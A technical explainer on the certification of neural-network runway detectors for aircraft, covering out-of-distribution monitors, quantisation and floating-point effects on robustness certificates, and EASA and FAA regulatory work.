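If developers can't collect images of every condition in advance, a runtime monitor could reject unfamiliar images in flight. Suppose 2 per cent of images come from conditions missing from the data, and the monitor provably rejects 95 per cent of those. The missing conditions could then cause undetected errors on at most 0.1 per cent of all images, instead of 2 per cent. Researchers call the monitor's task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it is difficult because the monitor has to learn from familiar images alone.

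In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether a monitor can, in principle, learn to detect unfamiliar images. They extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call the task learnable if some training method approaches the performance of the best monitor in its class as the number of familiar images grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

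If the pairs of distributions can be arbitrary, the task is unlearnable for any nontrivial class of models. Some images could then come from either distribution, and the best decision about them depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which cannot be determined from the training images.

Keeping the two distributions separate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose odd brightness levels are familiar, even levels are unfamiliar, and the monitor accepts a single range of brightness, so it can't separate the two. If unfamiliar images are rare, the best monitor accepts nearly everything, and if they are common, it rejects nearly everything. The training data again can't show which monitor is right. Fang and colleagues prove that this happens for any class of monitors with a finite VC dimension, provided that some monitor in the class can accept infinitely many images and every image is rejected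 by at least one monitor.

This theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital cameras, which can produce only a finite number of different images. But a related theorem applies to monitors that rank images by how familiar they look. If the comparisons such monitors make between pairs of images have VC dimension d, the task is unlearnable once there are at least (28d + 14) ln(14d + 7) possible images. For d = 10⁷, this is about 5 billion, which is fewer than the number of possible images with 33 pixels that are each either black or white.

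These results concern monitors that must handle every possible unfamiliar distribution. Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which the task is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, called non-uniform learnability. In learning theory, the number of examples required under such definitions can depend on the case, so a developer may not know in advance how many are enough.

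The theorems still allow a developer to build a monitor for a known condition such as night or fog. With examples of that condition, this is ordinary classification, and a held-out test can measure how often the monitor works. The result covers only the conditions in the test.

### Checking the corners against each other

A monitor can also examine the network's answer instead of the image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts a method from satellite navigation, where receivers look for a signal that is inconsistent with the others. The network predicts each corner coordinate together with a standard deviation for its error. The monitor then follows four steps:

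1. Find the aircraft pose that best fits the four predicted corners, with less weight on the uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the runway's surveyed corners would appear from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, then square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold t.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the sum exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2), because the four corners leave two spare coordinates. A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1 per cent of good answers, or about eight in an approach of 820 images. A threshold of 22.6 reduces this to one false alarm in 100 approaches.

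These rates depend heavily on the predicted standard deviations, which were about 20 per cent too small in the study. The researchers suggest enlarging them. Without this correction, the higher threshold would produce a false alarm about once in three approaches.

The researchers tested the monitor by copying an error the network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They introduced the same error into all the validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the monitor can detect a large inconsistency, but the researchers tested only this fault and reported no detection or false-alarm rate. They also split LARD's training images at random, so the validation images probably show runways the network had already seen. They leave real images to future work.

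The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. At an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a network might locate the wrong runway. That runway's four corners would fit a possible aircraft position, so the sum would be small.

### Three monitors compared

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published a comparison of three monitors on the same runway detector:

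- The position monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone in the ODD, assuming that other sensors supply them. It can't check the weather, because LARD has no weather data.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
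- The feature monitor looks at values in the detector's last layer. It rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges seen when the detector was right.

The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images taken from outside the approach cone. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box with an intersection over union below 0.7. The percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

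| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 21% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 11% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and feature | 28% | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected two fifths of the correct answers. Rejecting 41 per cent of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The feature monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors on this test, but the position and image monitors were only slightly better. Adding the image monitor to the other two didn't lower the error rate on accepted images.

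The image monitor is meant to detect degraded images, so the altered test images are a fairer way to evaluate it. The next table gives some of its results.

| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Light defocus | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Medium defocus | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
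| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 70% |
| Light noise | 32% | 99.8% | 100% |

Where the monitor caught every error, it rejected virtually every image. In each row, the share of errors caught is close to the share of images rejected, so the monitor detects the alteration rather than the detector's mistakes. In heavy fog, the detector was still right on 71 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected 94 per cent of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare.

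Medium frosted blur, which resembles ice on a window, is more worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's error rate without changing the share of images the monitor rejected, which stayed at 19 per cent. The monitor's four measurements apparently stayed within their normal ranges. Adding the feature monitor raised the share of errors caught to only 29 per cent.

The image monitor is deliberately simple, and the detector is far less accurate than a landing system needs, so better designs could change these figures considerably. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor reject too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system.

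### Proving that a monitor works

For a monitor to support a safety claim, its developer has to bound the probability that it accepts an answer when the detector has failed. The rate of undetected failures is

P(detector fails) × P(monitor accepts, given that the detector has failed).

If a detector fails on one approach in 10,000, the monitor may miss at most one in 1,000 of those failures for the system to meet the earlier target of 10⁻⁷ per approach. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires the monitor to catch 3,000 independent detector failures without missing any. Collecting that many failures would take about 30 million approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly.

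Developers can produce failures much faster by introducing faults, as in the test with the 184-metre error. But the measured detection rate then applies to their chosen mixture of faults, and other faults may occur in flight. The monitor's overall rejection rate is no substitute for the detection rate in flight, because the monitor may fail on the same images as the detector, as nearly happened with medium frosted blur.

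False alarms are easier to bound because they occur on familiar images, which the developer has. If calibration images and flight images are exchangeable, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives a threshold with a guaranteed average false-alarm rate. Scoring each landing approach by its most suspicious frame extends the guarantee to whole approaches. No similar argument guarantees the detection rate for unfamiliar images.

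Engineers can prove claims about missed failures when they can describe the fault exactly. For example, the protection levels of Bruvik and colleagues bound the position error when one corner is wrong and the others have ordinary errors. Engineers can also verify the rules of a position monitor with conventional methods, but this shows only that, if the sensors are right, the aircraft is inside the approach cone. No exact description of the fault exists for unfamiliar images.

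An alarm also has to come early enough for the crew to act on it. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers the last 280 metres before the threshold in four seconds. A monitor that waits for several suspicious frames will raise fewer false alarms, but it leaves the crew less time to act.

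## From the trained network to the aircraft computer

Even if flight conditions match the data, the network on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the theorems describe. Most robustness certificates treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. Training software evaluates this formula approximately, and the aircraft runs a converted copy, the inference model, often with lower-precision weights and on different hardware. A guarantee for the trained model carries over only if someone shows that the two models are close enough. Otherwise, the developer has to establish the guarantee again for the inference model.

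### Conversion steps

Cima and colleagues describe how a network gets from the training computers to the aircraft. There are roughly five steps:

1. The developer freezes the weights and removes the functions needed only for training. Some layers also change their behaviour. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training but not in flight.
2. The training software exports the network to a neutral file format such as ONNX, and the aircraft's tools import it. The two programs may treat the edges of an image differently or use different default settings for the same operation.
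3. The developer may prune the network, which means removing weights or filters that contribute little, or quantise it, which usually means replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers.
4. A compiler turns the network into instructions for the target hardware. It may merge operations, and it chooses one of several ways to compute each convolution.
5. The hardware executes the instructions, with its own rounding and timing.

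The third step changes the network most, but the computing load may make it necessary. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second can need about 10 trillion operations a second and 100 million weights.

In one experiment, pruning removed about 30 per cent of the arithmetic from a VGG-16 network, and its error on CIFAR-10 went from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent. The original and pruned networks could still disagree on up to 13.35 per cent of images if they made their errors on different ones. Developers also usually retrain a network after pruning it, so a certificate for the original network doesn't apply to the pruned one.

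### Rounding weights to 8 bits

The simplest form of quantisation divides each weight by a step size s and rounds the result to the nearest integer. With s = 0.01, 8-bit integers cover weights from −1.28 to 1.27. Suppose a tiny detector reports a runway whenever this score is positive:

0.704x₁ − 0.496x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two image regions, from 0 to 1. Quantisation turns the score into

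0.70x₁ − 0.50x₂.

For an image with x₁ = 0.71 and x₂ = 1, the trained detector computes a score of 0.0038 and reports a runway, while the quantised detector computes −0.0030 and doesn't report one.

Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005, so it changes the score by at most 0.01. An image therefore keeps its answer if the trained network's score before rounding is above 0.01 or below −0.01.

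For the runway corners, the error limits add up, as they did for a network and its stand-in. Suppose the two models' predictions never differ by more than half a pixel in any coordinate. If the trained model's corner coordinates are within 4.5 pixels of the truth, the inference model's are within 5. If the trained model has a certificate that no corner coordinate moves by more than 3 pixels, the limit for the inference model is 4 pixels, because the two models can differ by half a pixel on both the original and the altered image. The half-pixel bound has to hold for every image in the perturbation set, not just the tested ones.

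These bounds quickly become loose as networks grow. With 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the worst-case change in a single neuron is 5. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly, the typical change is at most about 0.09. Later layers can enlarge the worst case, so a proof may fail even when the two models give nearly identical answers.

Quantising the signals between layers adds another risk. In static quantisation, the developer runs sample images through the network to find the usual range of each signal, then uses that range to fix the scale. If snow produces a stronger signal than any of the samples did, the inference model cuts it off at the limit, while the trained model doesn't. Tests on familiar images can therefore underestimate how much the two models differ on unfamiliar ones. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, which usually preserves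 more accuracy, but any certificate still has to cover the rounded network.

### False certificates from floating-point rounding

Without quantisation, rounding errors are much smaller but don't disappear. The usual 32-bit floating-point format, float32, stores about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In this format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

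Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can defeat a certificate. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered image within the perturbation set that comes closest to a wrong answer.
3. Change that image's pixel values at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, staying within the set, until the running network misclassifies it.

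The attack was tested on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same convolutions. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| How the computer calculates convolutions | MNIST, false certificates in 32 cases | CIFAR-10, false certificates in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
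| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster but produces larger rounding errors, so a compiler that switches to it could invalidate a certificate without changing any weights.

These failures involve images that the verifier could barely certify. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a network designed for the purpose. They warn against just proving robustness for a slightly larger ε, because nobody knows how much larger it has to be.

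*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the practical risk. It examines the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which has machine-checked code and makes no rounding errors of its own. The certifier still issued false certificates for networks running in float32, but those Murray found for ordinary networks involved input changes with a total length between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

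Murray then altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so rounding loses much of the small signal. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

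An honest developer is unlikely to build such a network. For ordinary float32 networks, rounding is probably a much smaller problem than the differences between training images and images from real flights. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the ordinary network from the altered one, so a proof for an aircraft needs an explicit limit on rounding errors.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

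Murray's method supplies this limit for Lipschitz certificates. Let the margin be the winning class's score minus another class's score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic. The certificate holds if, for every other class,

computed margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin for the image itself, and E₂ does the same for every image within distance ε. Both are needed because the proof goes from the computed margin to the exact one, uses L to bound the exact margin of the altered image, then returns to computed values. With a computed margin of 0.50 and Lε = 0.45, exact arithmetic would give a certificate with 0.05 to spare. With rounding, the certificate still holds if E₁ and E₂ are 0.02 each, but not if they are 0.03 each.

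To find these limits, the method follows the error through the network:

Dₖ = aₖDₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Dₖ bounds the error after layer k and starts at zero. The factor aₖ is the most by which the layer can enlarge an incoming error. The term bₖ is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the strength of the signals and the number of terms in each sum.

The table shows the share of test images certified. The last column uses an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

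| Dataset | Radius ε | Exact arithmetic | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The networks lose few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the length of the input vector relative to ε, a ratio of 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture. For a 512 by 512 pixel colour image of medium brightness and an ε of 0.58, the ratio would be over 700, so a camera network could lose even more of its certificates.

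Murray tested only fully connected networks, not the convolutional networks typically used for camera images. The method certified nothing in 16-bit floating point. The theory is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is not. Murray also avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common training framework, because it replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which the main proof assumes does not happen.

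Quantisation is another way to avoid floating-point errors, because integer sums are exact in any order as long as they don't overflow. A 3 by 3 convolution over 512 channels adds 4,608 products of 8-bit numbers, and their sum is at most about 75 million, far below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate this integer arithmetic, bit for bit, into an optimisation problem. A proof then applies directly to the quantised network, however much it differs from the trained model. The solver must also be reliable, but Jia and Rinard note that solvers for such problems typically use floating-point arithmetic themselves.

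### Tests on the target computer

For statistical guarantees, the developer can avoid analyzing the conversion by running the held-out test on the aircraft computer. The inference model is then the fixed network in Hoeffding's inequality, so the bound accounts for any changes made during conversion. Conformal prediction works the same way if the developer computes the calibration scores with the inference model.

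Cima and colleagues recommend this approach where properties of the trained model can't be carried over with enough confidence, but they caution that an aircraft computer isn't built to process large datasets. At ten images a second, the roughly 55,000 test images in LARD 2.0 would take only an hour and a half, but the 500 hours of approach video needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would take three weeks. The test images must also not be used to set the quantisation scales or choose between converted versions.

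Bounds based on model size have to be recalculated for the converted network. With 8-bit weights, the earlier bound of 2,800 per cent for a million weights falls to 1,400 per cent, which is still vacuous.

Testing on the target computer can't transfer a robustness certificate, because the certificate has to hold for images nobody has tested, so developers need to compare the two models. Cima and colleagues distinguish several levels of agreement between them. The strongest is identical output for every input, which preserves every property of the function the network computes. The next is a difference below a fixed tolerance for every input, as in the half-pixel example. A weaker condition requires close agreement only on average or with high probability.

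Sampling can establish the last of these without labels. If the two models' corner positions differ by no more than half a pixel on 10,000 independent images, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that larger differences occur on at most 0.03 per cent of images. This is enough to apply an average error rate from one model to the other, but a single image in the remaining 0.03 per cent could violate a certificate. To prove the tolerance for every image in a set, a verifier can treat the two models as one network that takes an image and outputs the difference between their answers. This roughly doubles the size of the problem.

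*TAO* (2025) is a protocol for checking a network's computations. It applies tolerances to each operation, combining proven rounding bounds with tighter limits taken from measured errors. If two results differ too much, it traces the discrepancy to a single operation. An avionics developer could use the same idea to find the layer where a conversion went wrong. The measured limits are good for detecting unusual errors, but they don't prove that larger errors can't occur.

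### Predictable code and graphics processors

All this evidence is easier to use if the aircraft computer performs the same operations in the same order every time. Cima and colleagues give a short C program that applies a 3 by 3 filter to a 4 by 4 image by convolution. Its simple nested loops always perform 36 multiplications in the same order. An engineer can read it, bound its rounding errors and estimate its longest running time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concerns proofs about programs like this one rather than about the abstract formula.

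Such loops are too slow for a large network on a graphics processor, which gets its speed from performing thousands of operations at once. Neural network software often generates many versions of a convolution, times them on the actual device and keeps the fastest. A developer can make this choice once, before the software is installed, but the generated code is unlikely to be readable.

Daedalean raises more basic objections to graphics processors in an appendix to its report with EASA. Manufacturers don't disclose how their chips schedule tasks, and they rarely publish lists of known faults. One AMD chip needs about 650 kilobytes of the manufacturer's own code to run, some of which helps control power and scheduling. Manufacturers may also disable faulty areas of a chip and sell it as normal, so two units of the same product can take different times to do the same task. No theorem about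 the network's output covers such delays. If an aircraft is flying at 70 metres per second, a position that arrives a tenth of a second late is 7 metres out of date.

The company therefore prefers field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the developer can configure and inspect. They also give engineers control over memory and the order of operations. However, the developer has to design and verify the logic, and probably also a custom instruction set and the compiler that translates the network into it. Ordinary aviation processors come with more of the necessary evidence, but Cima and colleagues consider them too slow for camera networks.

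## What aviation regulators require

An aircraft maker must present its evidence to a certification authority, and the authorities designed their methods for software written by people. EASA has adapted those methods to neural networks and now asks for several of the guarantees in the previous sections by name, although it accepts that some cannot be achieved for large networks. The FAA prefers to agree on the evidence project by project.

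### Why software assurance stops at the weights

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers break the aircraft's functions down into written requirements. For example, one requirement might be that the landing display removes its guidance within half a second of losing the runway. Programmers trace each requirement to particular lines of code, and every line back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests run. If a part never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

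The amount of work depends on the design assurance level (DAL). Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophic failure, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Meeting the standard does not demonstrate a failure rate, but authorities treat careful development as a reason to trust programs whose reliability is too high to measure. Rushby and colleagues tried to quantify this reasoning.

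*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains where this approach fails for neural networks. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight, so engineers can't trace weights to requirements. Measuring coverage is of little use either. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test image can give 100 per cent coverage.

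Conventional methods can still show that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly. But a network that has memorised shuffled labels can run on the same code as a good runway detector, so both would pass the same code review and coverage test.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification coming up the right. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for learning in their first joint project, and EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) builds on the resulting W-shaped process. For the runway detector, it goes roughly as follows:

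1. Engineers set requirements for the learned component, define its ODD and state what the data must contain.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the architecture, loss and training method, and set acceptable levels for performance, stability and robustness.
4. They train the network and tune it on the validation set.
5. They verify the trained model on the test set, which completes the first V.
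6. They convert it into the inference model.
7. They verify the inference model and integrate it with the aircraft computer and camera.
8. They check that the data and the earlier verification were adequate, then verify the component against its original requirements.

EASA calls this work learning assurance. Parts of it protect the assumptions behind a held-out test. For example, EASA warns that improving the data or training after step 5 may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

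For safety-related functions, the test set must also have no data point in common with the other two sets. Taken literally, this rule would let a developer train on one video frame of a runway and test on the next. Dividing the data by airport, as in LARD 2.0, avoids this.

The final checks include measuring performance for every pair of ODD parameters. Ten yes-or-no parameters form 45 pairs, which gives 180 combinations to cover, compared with 1,024 for all ten parameters together. Checking pairs would reveal that a dataset has no distant runways in haze, but it could miss a gap that involves three conditions, such as distant runways in haze at dusk.

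### Objectives that call for guarantees

EASA's objectives for this process are in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. EASA can refer to the paper in individual certification projects, although it is not binding. Six of the objectives correspond closely to the guarantees in the earlier sections.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
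| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Bounds from learning theory, or from a large test set |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effects of changes in training data, starting weights or training settings |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Test cases with ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases with fog, snow, unfamiliar images and adversarial inputs, possibly with formal methods |
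| LM-14 | Verify the LM-04 bounds on the test set | A record showing that the bounds are valid |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not adversely altered the model's defined properties | A list of properties to preserve, and specific methods to check them, such as formal methods |

LM-04 is the most direct request for a theorem. EASA gives the VC bound derived earlier as a possible way to meet it and also mentions compression, but says that the bounds for large models are "often too large" without an unreasonable amount of training data. It doesn't rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, it suggests bounds obtained during testing, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

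The objective specifies neither a maximum gap nor a value for δ, so the applicant has to justify both. In defining the gap, EASA describes the error to be bounded as the "expected operational error", which the theorems cover only if the data represent real flights. The applicant has to show separately that they do.

Checking the bound under LM-14 can expose a false assumption. Suppose a detector has a training error of 1 per cent, and its bound limits the gap between training error and true error to 3 percentage points. If the detector gets 600 of 10,000 independent test images wrong, its true error is at least 4.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This exceeds the 4 per cent the bound allows, so the bound has failed, perhaps because the training images were not independent.

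However, a vacuous bound always passes this check. If the developer calculated the bound from the test set, comparing it with that same set also adds no evidence, and a real check would need a second set.

LM-11 includes the replacement of training examples, the change that defines uniform stability. It also mentions random starting weights, which differed, among other things, between the networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues. A developer could address LM-11 by retraining the detector many times and comparing the copies. EASA doesn't ask for a proven value of β.

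LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain, and EASA wants the disturbances to be representative of it. Current certificates for runway detectors fall far short of this. Those of Cohen and colleagues, for example, cover single images of approaches to one airport. EASA expects test cases for LM-12, so an applicant can meet it without a proof.

EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they appear to be limited to "local evaluations". It suggests that developers could also use these methods to find images that fool the network, then add those images to the dataset and retrain. Retraining may make the detector more robust, but it changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat any earlier proofs.

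EASA expects that meeting IMP-06 will require specific methods, such as formal ones. But it lists the Winograd method for convolutions among the changes allowed during implementation, provided the applicant confirms that the model's behaviour stays within the expected tolerances. In Jia and Rinard's attack, this method led to more false certificates than any other, so a tolerance that preserves average accuracy can be too loose to preserve a robustness certificate.

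*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain (ODD), but that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. Applicants still have to work out many of these tools and methods themselves.

### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find methods that would meet its objectives. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, summarises the final report from May 2024. The project used the three cases mentioned earlier: a speech system with a target word error rate of 10 per cent, a damage detector with a target accuracy of 95 per cent, and collision-avoidance networks that had to reproduce their lookup tables completely.

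The researchers obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but their bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. They warn that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on those measures could choose the worse network. They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulations, conformal prediction and analysis of individual errors.

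With an accuracy of 95 per cent, the researchers' damage detector may be useful to an inspector who examines the aircraft anyway, but they also ask how its errors are distributed. If most of them were missed lightning strikes, the average would hide a serious weakness.

They found that most verifiable robustness properties are local, except in some cases where the network has few inputs. The next table lists some of their judgements about which methods suit which task.

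| Task | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained or inference model | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics |
| Finding which states a system can reach | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scaling up | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

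For model stability, "suitable" means different things in the two columns. Statistical methods can estimate how often the detector is stable across the ODD, while formal methods can cover every disturbance in a stated set around one image. Numalis, one of the project's three partners, sells a formal verification tool, so the caution about formal methods is unlikely to reflect bias against them.

The results on data are more worrying for LM-04. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even some of them, and all the methods still needed careful expert analysis. A generalisation bound for flight therefore depends on expert judgement about the data, even if its mathematics is exact.

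### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. Level 1 systems, such as the landing display, assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate with a person.

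The proposal creates a general framework for all of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the requirements depend on how much authority the AI has and on its effect on safety. A second proposal will connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

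EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. An automatic landing without a pilot on board would be Level 3.

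EASA's public summaries of the two proposals don't mention LM-04 or the other numbered objectives, so they don't show whether the wording has changed. But the general demand remains. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties".

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 3, reports that the W-shaped process also remains. EASA now describes the ODD as a proxy for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a specific rule, but they can show that it was produced within the declared conditions. This is much weaker than tracing it to a rule, because a detector can be wrong on an image that meets every condition in its ODD.

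The post also describes a new provision called net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This might help a traffic detector that misses some aircraft but finds many that pilots would have overlooked. The developer would still need evidence of the benefit, including data on how often pilots miss other aircraft without the system and whether they look outside less when they have it.

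### The unfinished joint standard

European and American authorities usually rely on jointly written standards such as DO-178C, which help each accept the other's approvals. In 2019, two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, formed a joint committee to write similar standards for AI. Its planned standard for machine learning has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, while the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so developers may have to start using the standard without them.

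The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover aircraft, air traffic management and the whole path from requirements to the finished component, and reflects experience from a range of real projects.

The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, and nothing above level C. EASA likewise said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. The committee presents the level C limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of new technology, but it also makes statistical evidence more practical to collect. The fleet of 100 test aircraft in the earlier example could demonstrate the large-aeroplane objective for major failures in three years, but would need 300 years for hazardous failures.

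The limit would normally exclude the Daedalean landing system from large aeroplanes, where the hazardous failures it could contribute to require level B. Rules for small aeroplanes allow lower levels for failures of the same severity, so the system might still qualify in the aircraft it was designed for.

### The FAA and the first projects

The FAA starts from individual applications and plans to develop general standards from them. An applicant with an unusual design can use a document called an issue paper to agree with the agency on a method of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap, in which the agency favours starting with low-criticality functions and distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in operation. The FAA will concentrate on learned systems first.

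The main example is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes every decision.

The company gave the FAA the network's design and ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The two sides then recorded the agreed method of compliance in an approved issue paper. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

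This is an important precedent, but it doesn't solve the main problem for cameras, which is that a runway detector has no source of reference answers. Collins has a conventional algorithm that can supply them for its network, much as the lookup tables do for ACAS Xu.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list visual traffic detection and visual landing or runway-incursion detection among the concrete uses of AI. The Concept Paper applies parts of its guidance to the Daedalean landing system and to an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA describes these examples as demonstrators for the guidance, which does not amount to approving the systems for flight.

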